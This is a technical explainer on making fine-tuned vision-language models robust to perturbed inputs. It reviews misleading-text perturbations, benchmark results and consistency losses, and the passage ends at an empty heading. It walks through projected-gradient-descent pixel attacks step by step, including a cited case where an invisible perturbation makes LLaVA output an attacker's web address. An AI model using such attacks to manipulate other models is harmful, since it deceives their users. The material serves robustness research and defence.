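# Making fine-tuned vision-language models robust to perturbed inputs with KL and Jensen-Shannon consistency losses

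## The models, the perturbations and the three remedies

A vision-language model takes an image and a piece of text and returns a label, a score for how well the two match, or an answer in words. Developers usually start with a model already trained on a large, general collection of images and text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a specific task, such as sorting photographs into categories or answering questions about them.

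A model that does well on ordinary test inputs can do much worse when the image or text is altered. Cai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, a widely used open model, on Mini-ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The model's clean accuracy, its score on unaltered inputs, was 95.3%. Its perturbed accuracy, its score after a stated alteration, was only 43.5% when the prompt also contained a sentence that tied a wrong category to the picture. Ordinary fine-tuning on questions about images did not help, and left perturbed accuracy at 41.5%.

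### Two designs

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. They turn pictures and captions into embeddings, which are vectors of the same length that represent the content. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two networks together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step took a batch of 32,768 pairs and compared the image and caption embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It then adjusted both networks to make each image embedding more similar to the embedding of its own caption and less similar to those of the other captions in the batch.

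The same comparison serves to classify images. The user writes a short text for each category, typically "A photo of a {label}." with the class name filled in, and the text encoder embeds each one. CLIP embeds the image, measures its similarity to every text and converts the similarities into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp\big(s\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t_k))\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(s\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t_j))\big)}$$

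Here *x* is the image, φ the image encoder, ψ the text encoder, *t<sub>k</sub>* the text for category *k*, and *s* a scale learned in training. The model predicts the category with the highest probability. The wording of the texts has some effect. Radford and colleagues found that using the template instead of bare class names raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, by 1.3 percentage points. But the developer normally fixes the texts in advance, and Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust CLIP* that the image encoder alone then determines the classifier. After that, only a change to the image can disturb the prediction.

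LLaVA, InstructBLIP and Qwen2.5-VL have a different design and produce text. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built the first LLaVA by joining CLIP's image encoder to Vicuna, an open language model. The encoder produces a grid of vectors, each for one part of the image. A projector, in this first version a single matrix, converts each vector to the length of the language model's word embeddings. The language model then receives the image vectors and the words of the question as one sequence and generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

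Later the same year, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network and accepts images of 336 by 336 pixels. InstructBLIP adds the Q-Former between the encoder and the language model, which condenses the grid into fewer vectors. Qwen2.5-VL has the same basic parts as LLaVA: an encoder, a projector and a language model. In all three, the user's text and the image content end up in the same sequence, so a perturbation in either can change the answer.

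### Which parts fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning usually updates only part of the model. LLaVA's first stage trains only the projector, on about 595,000 image–caption pairs. The second stage also trains the language model, but the encoder stays frozen throughout. LoRA, a variant that needs fewer computing resources, also freezes the language model's original weights and instead trains small matrices that add a correction to them. *OnceSelect* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, fine-tunes LLaVA with LoRA.

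InstructBLIP's developers updated only the Q-Former during instruction tuning. Cai and colleagues instead froze the Q-Former and trained the projection layer and the language model, because they had observed that a Q-Former trained on deliberately misleading inputs developed unstable representations and learned spurious links between image and text. They report this without giving figures, so it explains their choice but is weak evidence about Q-Formers in general.

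Researchers who study attacks on the image train the image encoder, which everyone else freezes. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned only CLIP's image encoder, then put it into LLaVA in place of the original, leaving the projector and language model unchanged. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, arguing that separate adversarial training for each task would take too much compute.

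| Recipe | Parts that learn | Parts that stay frozen |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, first stage | projector | vision encoder, language model |
| LLaVA, second stage | projector, language model | vision encoder |
| LLaVA with LoRA (*OnceSelect*) | projector, added matrices | vision encoder, original language-model weights |
| InstructBLIP, original recipe | Q-Former | vision encoder, language model |
| InstructBLIP (Cai and colleagues) | projection layer, language model | vision encoder, Q-Former |
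| LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL (Cai and colleagues) | projector, language model | vision encoder |
| CLIP encoder for LLaVA (Schlarmann and colleagues; Wang and colleagues) | vision encoder | projector, language model |

The choice of which parts to train limits what any remedy can achieve. If the encoder is frozen, a damaging change to the pixels shifts the image embeddings by the same amount before and after fine-tuning, so the later parts of the model have to learn to answer correctly from the shifted embeddings. If only the encoder is trained, the language model handles a misleading sentence much as it did before. Two robustness figures for "LLaVA" may therefore reflect training on different parts of the model.

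### Classification as a multiple-choice question

CLIP assigns a probability to every category, but a language model produces words. It may well reply to a photograph of a beagle with "a small dog on a lawn", which is true but hard to score. Researchers avoid this problem by turning classification into multiple-choice questions. The model receives the photograph, a question about what it shows and a short list of lettered options, one of which is the correct class name. LLaVA-1.5's training already included questions of this form, with the instruction "Answer with the option's letter from the given choices directly." Cai and colleagues converted Mini-ImageNet and Caltech-101, another set of labelled photographs, into such questions. They did the same with two text-only tests: OpenBookQA, which asks elementary science questions, and MMLU, which covers a wide range of academic subjects. These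 tests need no picture, but the models take one as input, so the default is an image of random pixels.

The conversion to multiple choice makes the task easier, because the model chooses among a few options instead of all the categories in a dataset. How much easier depends on which wrong options the researcher supplies. LLaVA's 95.3% on Mini-ImageNet is therefore not comparable with the 76.2% that Radford and colleagues reported for CLIP on ImageNet, where the model had to choose among all 1,000 classes. The model's probabilities also now apply to the tokens of its answer, so a consistency loss has to compare token probabilities. Finally, the question lists wrong class names, and a misleading sentence can point to one of them.

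### Kinds of perturbation

The smallest alterations are to individual pixels. In one example from Schlarmann and colleagues, LLaVA describes a photograph as a busy city street full of people and traffic. They then change each pixel value by at most 4/255 of its range, too little for a person to notice, and LLaVA responds with an invitation to visit a web address chosen by the attacker. The limit of 4/255 is called the perturbation budget and is usually written ε. An attacker can change every pixel by up to ε, in whatever pattern works best.

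Corruptions are alterations that happen without an adversary. For example, saving a photograph as a low-quality JPEG discards fine detail and can leave visible blocks and smeared edges. Blur from a moving camera and grain from a dim room are also corruptions. A corruption may change some pixels by far more than 4/255, but the pattern comes from the file format or the camera, and nobody designed it to fool the model.

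An irrelevant image can lower a model's accuracy on text-only questions. When Cai and colleagues attached unrelated photographs to OpenBookQA questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 62.4% with random pixels and 62.5% with a plain black image. The drop seems to come from recognisable content, which the model uses in its answer even though it is irrelevant to the question.

The misleading-text perturbation leaves the image and the question intact but adds a false description to the start of the prompt. For example, if the photograph shows a guitar and the options include a violin, the prompt opens with a sentence describing a violin in the picture. A person would disregard that sentence. A milder version opens with a true but unrelated scientific fact. It lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on Mini-ImageNet by about two points, while the misleading description lowered it by more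 than fifty.

Researchers can also alter the embeddings inside the model instead of the input. Cai and colleagues do this during training. One variant adds random Gaussian noise to the token embeddings, and another adds small shifts computed to raise the model's error. Such shifts can affect both image and text, and they allow small changes to text, which are hard to make in the input because words are discrete. However, a shifted word embedding will generally match no word in the vocabulary, and there may be no picture that produces a given shifted image embedding. Someone who can only upload a file or type a prompt cannot make these changes directly, so robustness to them is useful in practice only to the extent that it carries over to real inputs.

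### The worst item on a list and the worst that a search can find

"Worst case" has two meanings in this literature. In the first, researchers test a model under each perturbation on a short, fixed list, which is the same for every model, and report the lowest score as the model's worst-of-list accuracy. For photographs, the main list that Cai and colleagues use has two entries, the unrelated fact and the misleading description. For text questions, it has an unrelated photograph and a black or white canvas.

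In the second meaning, an algorithm searches for a perturbation that makes the model fail. The algorithm, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), uses the model's gradients to adjust the perturbation step by step within the budget, separately for each input. The model's accuracy under this attack is called attacked accuracy. A colour image of 336 by 336 pixels contains 338,688 values, and the search can move each of them up or down, so no list of perturbations comes close to covering the possibilities. The search may still miss the most damaging perturbation, so attacked accuracy is only an upper limit on accuracy under the worst perturbation, and a better attack could lower it.

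A model's good score on a fixed list of perturbations is poor evidence that it will withstand a search for harmful ones. The unrelated facts that barely affected LLaVA-1.5-7B come from such a list. When Schlarmann and colleagues searched for pixel perturbations within 4/255, the same model's score on VQAv2, a benchmark of short questions about photographs, fell from 74.5 to 0.0. The tasks differ, so the two drops are not directly comparable, but no one could have predicted the second from the first.

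A model that handles the perturbations it was fine-tuned on may fail even on close variants of them. After Cai and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on the listed perturbations, it scored 98.1% on Mini-ImageNet with misleading descriptions. On Food-101, a set of photographs of dishes not used in the training, its score fell from 91.3% on clean inputs to 40.2% with misleading text. The model had apparently learned mostly to disregard misleading text about the categories it was trained on.

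A model that resists a search for the worst perturbation may still fail on a fixed list of perturbations. Resistance to the search would guarantee resistance to the list only if every item on the list fell within the search's budget and the search reliably found the worst perturbation there. The lists in use do not meet the first condition, because they include irrelevant images, misleading sentences and heavy compression. A budget of 4/255 per pixel is too small to turn one photograph into another or to allow heavy compression, and it does not cover the text of the prompt. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that somebody can always think of a new misleading input to add to their list, and that their optimised perturbations cover only small, bounded changes to embeddings.

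### Three remedies

A consistency loss adds a penalty to the usual training objective. The model processes an input and a perturbed version of it, and the penalty grows with the KL or Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two output distributions.

Random noise training adds new random values, usually Gaussian, to the pixels or embeddings at each step and trains the model to give the correct answer. A related technique, randomised smoothing, also adds noise at prediction time and takes a majority vote of the model's predictions on many noisy copies of the input.

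At each step, adversarial training searches for the perturbation that most increases the current model's loss within a fixed budget, then trains the model on the perturbed input. When applied to an existing model, this is called adversarial fine-tuning. The search adds computation to every step.

Developers can combine the three remedies. The full method of Cai and colleagues uses listed perturbations, optimised shifts in the embeddings and a consistency loss, so any improvement it brings cannot be credited to the consistency loss alone.

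## Measuring how much accuracy a fine-tuned model loses

A developer measures the drop in accuracy by running the model on the same test items with and without a perturbation. The developer should fix the list of perturbations, and the budget for any optimised attack, before looking at results, and use the same ones for every model. Otherwise one model can appear more robust than another only because the developer tested it with weaker perturbations.

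Creating a perturbation involves choices, such as which wrong option a misleading description names and which collection an irrelevant photograph comes from. The developer should make these choices once and save the perturbed inputs, so that the same ones can be used before and after fine-tuning. If the model is tested with a false description of a violin before fine-tuning and a false description of a drum afterwards, part of the difference between the two scores may come from the descriptions. Random sampling causes a similar problem, because the model's answer can change even when the input stays the same. Cai and colleagues avoid this by setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always outputs the most probable next token.

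### Accuracy and changed answers

For each item, the developer records the correct answer, the model's answer to the original input and its answer to each perturbed version. Clean accuracy and perturbed accuracy follow directly. The same records also give the prediction change rate, which is the share of items where the perturbation changes the model's answer:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[a_i \neq a_i']$$

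Here *n* is the number of items, *a<sub>i</sub>* is the model's answer to item *i*, and *a′<sub>i</sub>* is its answer to the perturbed version. The bracketed term equals 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match. Cai and colleagues define this measure but report only accuracy in their tables.

The change rate can be much higher than the loss of accuracy, because some changes cancel out. Let *b* be the share of items that go from right to wrong, *r* the share that go from wrong to right, and *w* the share that go from one wrong answer to another. Then:

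$$\text{accuracy lost} = b - r, \qquad C = b + r + w$$

An unrelated photograph lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on OpenBookQA from 62.4% to 56.4%. These figures are compatible with any change rate between 6.0% and 81.2%. At the lowest rate, the photograph makes 6% of the answers go from correct to wrong and leaves the rest unchanged. At the highest, it changes most of the answers, but the new correct answers nearly make up for the lost ones. A developer would have good reason to worry about a model with the higher rate, but couldn't tell it from the other by accuracy alone.

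A developer can measure the change rate without knowing the correct answers, so it can also be measured on unlabelled inputs from real users. A low rate does not show that a model is accurate, because a model that chose option A for every question would have a change rate of zero and poor accuracy. The measure also assumes that the correct answer stays the same. If someone edits a photograph of three boats to remove one, a model asked to count the boats should change its answer.

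### The worst perturbation overall and the worst for each item

There are two ways to compute a worst case over several perturbations, and they can give very different numbers. Suppose a model answers ten items correctly in their original form, but fails on items 1–3 under perturbation A and on items 4–6 under perturbation B.

| Items | Original | Perturbation A | Perturbation B | Right under both A and B |
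|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | right | wrong | right | no |
| 4–6 | right | right | wrong | no |
| 7–10 | right | right | right | yes |
| Accuracy | 100% | 70% | 70% | 40% |

Worst-of-list accuracy is 70%, because neither perturbation by itself causes more than three failures. But if the tester chooses the more harmful perturbation for each item separately, the model survives only on items 7–10, and its accuracy is 40%. In symbols, with *c<sub>ij</sub>* equal to 1 if the model answers item *i* correctly under perturbation *j* and 0 otherwise:

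$$\text{worst of list} = \min_j \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_{ij}, \qquad \text{worst for each item} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_j c_{ij}$$

The second number is never higher than the first. They are equal if one perturbation breaks every item that the others break, for example if A and B both broke items 1–3. Which one to use depends on the threat. Worst-of-list accuracy suits a fault that affects all inputs in the same way, such as a web page that adds the same kind of irrelevant text to every prompt. The second number is more relevant when a person can try several perturbations on each input.

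Cai and colleagues report worst-of-list accuracy, but their figures for the separate perturbations also put limits on the stricter measure, which counts an item as correct only if the model answers it correctly under every perturbation. On Mini-ImageNet, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave wrong answers to 6.6% of items with an unrelated fact in the prompt and to 56.5% with a misleading description. Between 56.5% and 63.1% of items therefore fail under at least one of the two, so accuracy on the stricter measure lies between 36.9% and 43.5%. The range is narrow because the misleading description causes nearly all the errors. With a longer list of equally harmful perturbations, the range could be very wide, and the developer would need the answers to individual items to compute the stricter accuracy.

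### Searching with projected gradient descent

An optimised attack also chooses a perturbation for each item separately, usually with projected gradient descent. This algorithm requires access to the model's weights, which it leaves unchanged, and it modifies only the input. For an image *x* with correct answer *y*, it works as follows:

1. Choose a budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps *T*. Start with a perturbation δ whose values are random numbers between −ε and ε.
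2. Run the model on *x* + δ and compute the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ. For each pixel value, the sign of the gradient shows whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
4. Move every value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Cut any value above ε back to ε and any value below −ε back to −ε. Then make sure that *x* + δ is still a valid image, with no pixel darker than black or brighter than white.
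6. Repeat steps 2–5 until *T* steps are complete, and check whether the model now answers incorrectly.

Steps 3–5 amount to the following update rule:

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\Big(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(f(x+\delta^{(t)}),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

Π is the projection in step 5, and *f* is the model. Suppose the budget is 4/255, the step size is 1/255, and one pixel value has a perturbation of +3/255. A positive gradient moves the perturbation to +4/255. A second positive gradient would move it to +5/255, but the projection returns it to +4/255, where it stays until the gradient becomes negative. If the budget limited the overall length of δ instead of each value, the projection would shrink the whole perturbation.

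For a model that generates text, the loss covers the tokens of the correct answer. An attacker who wants a particular output, such as a web address, can instead lower the loss for that output. Reports of accuracy under attack should state the perturbation budget, the step size, the number of steps and the number of random starts, because a weak attack overestimates accuracy.

Cai and colleagues use a variant of this algorithm in which the step is α times the gradient rather than its sign. Values with small gradients therefore move very little, whereas the standard version moves every value with a nonzero gradient by the full α. They apply the variant to embeddings, and only during training. All the accuracies in their diagnosis come from a fixed list, so none is an attacked accuracy.

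### Models before any further training

The January 2026 revision of Cai and colleagues' paper covers 15 models with no further training. The Mini-ImageNet test has 2,000 items and the OpenBookQA test has 1,000. The table gives percentage accuracy for ten of the models.

| Model | Mini-ImageNet, clean | With unrelated fact | With misleading description | OpenBookQA, random pixels | With unrelated photograph |
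|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 92.0 | 87.1 | 13.6 | 50.8 | 46.2 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 93.0 | 81.6 | 50.9 | 44.7 | 39.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.3 | 93.4 | 43.5 | 62.4 | 56.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 95.6 | 94.1 | 73.0 | 65.9 | 63.8 |
| LLaVA-Next-7B | 93.4 | 90.0 | 28.5 | 54.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaVA-Next-34B | 98.0 | 96.3 | 90.2 | 87.7 | 85.7 |
| LLaVA-Next-72B | 97.7 | 97.8 | 83.0 | 88.2 | 86.2 |
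| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 98.9 | 98.5 | 94.9 | 79.9 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99.3 | 99.3 | 96.5 | 86.2 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99.3 | 98.8 | 97.2 | 87.0 | 85.7 |

The accuracy losses on Mini-ImageNet come entirely from altered text, because the model receives the same photograph in all three conditions. InstructBLIP-7B scores 92.0% on the clean items, and a sentence in the prompt lowers its accuracy to 13.6%. These results therefore don't measure how the models cope with blur, compression or optimised changes to the pixels.

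A score of 13.6% also suggests that the model follows the false sentence rather than merely being confused by it. Random guessing would score 25% with four options and 14.3% with seven, so 13.6% is below chance for questions with seven or fewer options.

Clean accuracy is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses on perturbed inputs. The ten models' clean scores are within eight percentage points of each other, but their scores with a misleading description range from 13.6% to 97.2%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B loses only about three points. Cai and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that larger models are more robust. They describe steady improvement with size among the LLaVA-Next models, but LLaVA-Next-72B does worse with a misleading description than the 34B model, and both do worse than Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which is less than a tenth the size of either. LLaVA-Next-7B also does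 worse than the older LLaVA-1.5-7B. Model family, which brings different training data and a different language model, seems to matter at least as much as size.

Irrelevant images have a smaller effect on text questions, but they affect different models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which loses little accuracy on misleading text, loses 5.3 points on OpenBookQA when an unrelated photograph accompanies the question. In another table of the same paper, with slightly different baselines, it loses 8.4 points, more than LLaVA-1.5-7B's 6.0. On MMLU, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy drops only from 46.3% to 45.2%, but its low clean score leaves it fewer correct answers to lose.

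The choice of perturbations can change these results considerably. Outside their main list, Cai and colleagues also tested unrelated screenshots of phone apps. With a screenshot attached, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on OpenBookQA fell from 85.9% to 69.3%, about twice the loss caused by unrelated photographs, and its accuracy on MMLU fell from 69.3% to 57.0%. Screenshots contain text, and a model that reads text in images well may have more trouble ignoring it, though the experiment does not test this explanation. When the models classified photographs, the researchers added a snippet of text from scanned forms, with recognition errors. This lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on Mini-ImageNet from 95.3% to 88.9% but hardly affected Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

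The same perturbation can also do much more damage on one dataset than on another. Unrelated facts lowered InstructBLIP-7B's accuracy by only five points on Mini-ImageNet, but on Food-101, a dataset of food photographs, they lowered it from 67.9% to 20.1%, nearly as far as misleading descriptions did (to 18.7%). The model's confidence on these photographs was lower to begin with, which may have given the text more influence. Developers who have measured robustness on one dataset should therefore measure it again on the images their model will process.

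Asking the model to reason first did not help. When Cai and colleagues instructed LLaVA-1.5-7B to consider what the image shows, what the question asks and whether any part of the prompt is misleading, its accuracy on Mini-ImageNet with misleading descriptions fell from 43.5% to 28.9%, and its clean accuracy fell to 81.7%. R1-OneVision-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with additional training in step-by-step reasoning, dropped from 96.5% to 84.7% on Caltech-101 when the prompt contained a misleading description, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B dropped only from 99.1% to 97.2%. R1-OneVision-7B's written reasoning sometimes identified the extra material as irrelevant, but often used it as evidence for the answer.

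### Models after ordinary fine-tuning

Cai and colleagues tested whether more training on images and questions would teach a model to use the image. They fine-tuned six models for one pass over ordinary question-answering data, without perturbations. The LLaVA and Qwen models received about 625,000 examples from LLaVA's instruction data. The InstructBLIP models also received about 110,000 examples about text in images. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after fine-tuning.

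| Model | Mini-ImageNet, clean | Mini-ImageNet, misleading description | Caltech-101, misleading description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 98.9 → 98.8 | 94.9 → 95.3 | 94.4 → 94.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99.3 → 99.2 | 96.3 → 96.0 | 97.2 → 95.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.3 → 94.3 | 43.5 → 41.5 | 57.4 → 46.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 95.6 → 94.6 | 73.0 → 72.0 | 77.4 → 80.2 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 92.0 → 95.6 | 13.6 → 16.3 | 17.5 → 23.1 |
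| InstructBLIP-13B | 93.0 → 95.6 | 50.9 → 8.0 | 51.0 → 11.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made little difference to the problem for most of the models. The exception was InstructBLIP-13B, whose clean accuracy on Mini-ImageNet rose by 2.6 points while its accuracy with misleading descriptions fell from 50.9% to 8.0%. A developer who looked only at clean accuracy would have concluded that the training had improved the model.

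One plausible explanation is that the text in ordinary training data is nearly always reliable, so relying on every statement in the prompt does not hurt a model during training and may help it. But this does not explain why InstructBLIP-7B improved slightly on the same data. The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning can greatly increase a model's reliance on misleading text, but it does not show when this will happen.

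The paper gives two different baselines for InstructBLIP-13B. In the first version, which Cai and colleagues published in May 2025, the table that compares untreated models gives 93.0%, 81.6% and 50.9% on Mini-ImageNet. The table that compares training methods gives 95.6%, 94.1% and 73.0% for the same untreated model. Those three figures and the other eleven in the row exactly match the ones for LLaVA-1.5-13B, so the row was probably copied by mistake. The January 2026 revision still contains it. The figures in the first table fit the paper's text better, which reports a loss of more than five points for InstructBLIP-13B on text questions with an irrelevant image. On OpenBookQA, the first table's figures give a loss of 5.3 points, while the copied row gives 2.1.

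The mistake does not affect the finding about misleading text, because 8.0% is far below either baseline, but it reverses the result for text questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, InstructBLIP-13B scored 58.6% on OpenBookQA, which is 7.3 points below the copied baseline of 65.9% but 13.9 points above the 44.7% baseline. The baseline for questions about images is also doubtful, since two of its three scores are identical to those of LLaVA-1.5-13B. The 2026 revision also mislabels a short table in the main text, which gives OpenBookQA results under the heading of MMLU. Anyone citing these experiments should therefore take the numbers from the full tables in the appendix and check the untreated models separately.

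Fine-tuning on classification alone produced an even worse result. VLMClassifier is LLaVA-1.5-7B further trained on ImageNet, the source of the Mini-ImageNet photographs. In tests by Cai and colleagues, it scored only 15.1% on clean Mini-ImageNet items and 0.0% on perturbed ones. The model could probably still recognise the objects but had learned to answer with a category name instead of an option letter. A developer who sees such a low clean score should read some of the model's answers before drawing conclusions about robustness.

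### When the image changes

Schlarmann and colleagues found that an optimised attack on the pixels can reduce undefended LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on VQAv2 to zero. The attack works through the image encoder, which LLaVA takes from CLIP, so there is little reason to expect CLIP to do better when it classifies images by itself. The attacker only needs to move the image embedding closer to the text embedding of a wrong category.

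Most images that a model processes are not attacks, but they may still differ from its training images. Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) measured how ordinary fine-tuning affects accuracy under these natural shifts in *FRAMES-VQA*. They used LoRA to fine-tune PaliGemma-3B, a small open model from Google, on about 444,000 questions from VQAv2. They then tested it on VQAv2's validation questions and on nine other datasets that it had not seen in fine-tuning. Each question comes with answers from ten people, and the model's answer earns a third of a point for each person who gave it, up to one point.

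| Dataset | How it differs from VQAv2 | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | no difference | 54.42 | 86.29 |
| IV-VQA | image lacks an object that does not affect the answer | 63.95 | 94.43 |
| CV-VQA | image lacks an object that affects the answer | 44.72 | 69.36 |
| VQA-Rephrasings | different wording of the question | 50.10 | 78.90 |
| VQA-CP | different links between question types and answers | 54.29 | 86.21 |
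| VQA-CE | questions on which common shortcuts fail | 30.68 | 71.73 |
| AdVQA | questions that people wrote to make a model fail | 30.46 | 49.82 |
| TextVQA | questions about text in the image | 14.86 | 42.08 |
| VizWiz | users' own photographs, often of poor quality | 16.84 | 22.92 |
| OK-VQA | questions that require outside knowledge | 28.60 | 48.30 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on all ten datasets, but in earlier work on image classification it often raised accuracy on familiar images and lowered it on unfamiliar ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the models are fine-tuned. Researchers typically fine-tune a classifier by discarding the text encoder, adding a new output layer and using a different loss from the one in pre-training, whereas fine-tuning for question answering keeps the same model and loss. Some of the improvement may also come from learning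 to give short answers, which are more likely to match the answers the ten people gave.

However, accuracy rose less on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, so the gap between them grew. The model's average on the three most distant datasets (TextVQA, VizWiz and OK-VQA) was 34.3 points below its VQAv2 score before fine-tuning and 48.5 points below it afterwards. On VizWiz, the dataset closest to ordinary users' photographs, accuracy rose by only six points, to 22.92. Whether fine-tuning made this model more robust depends on the definition. It answered more unfamiliar questions correctly, but its VQAv2 score became a worse predictor of its accuracy on other datasets.

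These gaps don't measure accuracy loss the way the paired tests described above do, because most of the datasets contain different questions, and some are harder or easier than others. For example, the fine-tuned model scored eight points higher on IV-VQA than on VQAv2, but deleting objects from the photographs is unlikely to have made it more accurate. Comparing scores on each dataset before and after fine-tuning is sounder, because the dataset stays the same.

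Natural shifts also have no budget that a researcher can fix in advance. Huang and colleagues instead estimate the size of a shift from the embeddings. They compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the embeddings of the training data, and then the Mahalanobis distance of each test embedding *z*:

$$S(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

This is the distance from the centre of the training data, with less weight on directions in which the training data vary a lot. The researchers compute it separately for images, for questions and for both together. After fine-tuning, the combined distance correlated more strongly with the question distance than before, so unusual wording had more influence on the model's representation of the whole input. This agrees with the sensitivity to text that Cai and colleagues found, though a correlation between distances does not show that the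 wording caused any wrong answers.

Some fine-tuning methods try to preserve robustness by keeping the weights close to their pre-trained values. One of them, FTP, limits how far each layer's weights can change. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, it scored 81.77 on VQAv2, 4.5 points below ordinary fine-tuning, but 49.12 on TextVQA, seven points above it. It also had the highest scores on the other two distant datasets. WiSE-FT, which averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning, did worse than ordinary fine-tuning overall. It scored 71.36 on VQAv2 and averaged 53.48 on the nine other datasets, where ordinary fine-tuning averaged 62.64. Averaging can restore robustness that fine-tuning has destroyed, but here there was none to restore because the pre-trained model was worse than the fine-tuned one on every dataset.

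Geometry problems allow a more controlled test, because a researcher can redraw a diagram without changing the answer. Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, built 926 such problems from symbolic descriptions that list facts such as which lines are perpendicular. They drew eight diagrams from each description, rotating or flipping the figure in some and renaming points or adding lines in others. They measured how often a model gave the same answer to different versions, which is the opposite of the prediction change rate. They redrew the diagrams instead of changing individual pixels because an abnormal-looking image can change a model's answer even if its meaning stays the same.

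Chung and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for producing correct answers, made answers more consistent across the redrawn diagrams. Supervised fine-tuning on worked examples with images made them less consistent, probably because the models overfitted to the diagrams in their training data. R1-OneVision-7B, which lost so much accuracy to misleading descriptions on Caltech-101, had this kind of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

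The finding is a reason for caution about supervised fine-tuning, but it does not show that the method itself is at fault, because the researchers compared models that other groups had already trained with different data and recipes. They also consider the supervised data with images weak because its problems are easier than those in text-only collections. Better examples, or the same examples with several versions of each diagram, might not have the same effect. Agreement between answers also differs from accuracy, because a model can give the same wrong answer to all eight diagrams.

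## How KL and Jensen-Shannon consistency losses work

A developer cannot train a model directly on the prediction change rate. Each item contributes either 0 or 1, so the gradient doesn't show how to adjust the weights. A consistency loss instead compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options for the original and perturbed inputs. These probabilities change smoothly with the weights, and they can reveal a problem before the answer changes. If a perturbation lowers the probability of the correct option from 0.95 to 0.55, the model still answers correctly, but a slightly stronger perturbation might change the answer.

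The whole training loss is:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} + \lambda\, D(p, q)$$

The supervised term, *L*<sub>sup</sub>, is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. *D* is the divergence between *p*, the model's output distribution for the original input, and *q*, its distribution for the perturbed version. The weight λ sets how much the divergence contributes to the total loss. TRADES, a form of adversarial training, and some methods for training smoothed classifiers use this kind of penalty.

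Methods differ in which inputs the supervised term covers. Cai and colleagues apply it to both the original and the perturbed input, so their models also train directly on the correct answer to the perturbed input. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) applies it only to images altered by an attack, and the unaltered images enter the loss only through the divergence.

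### The two divergences

The KL divergence of *q* from *p* is:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

It is zero only if the distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit, because the ratio grows without bound as *q<sub>k</sub>* approaches zero. Swapping *p* and *q* generally gives a different number. The Jensen-Shannon divergence removes both properties by comparing each distribution with their average, *m*:

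$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

Because *m<sub>k</sub>* is at least half of *p<sub>k</sub>* and at least half of *q<sub>k</sub>*, neither *p<sub>k</sub>*/*m<sub>k</sub>* nor *q<sub>k</sub>*/*m<sub>k</sub>* can exceed 2. The JS divergence therefore cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.693 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

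Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 on the original photograph, but a perturbation moves most of that probability to a wrong class. The table shows how much each class contributes to the divergences.

| | Correct class | Wrong class A | Wrong class B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original output, *p* | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Perturbed output, *q* | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1 |
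| Contribution to KL(*p*‖*q*) | 1.354 | −0.132 | −0.035 | 1.19 |
| Contribution to KL(*q*‖*p*) | −0.301 | 1.847 | 0.069 | 1.62 |
| Contribution to JS | 0.120 | 0.168 | 0.004 | 0.29 |

KL(*p*‖*q*) is large here because the correct class lost probability, and KL(*q*‖*p*) is large because wrong class A gained it. The JS divergence reflects both changes.

### AugMix

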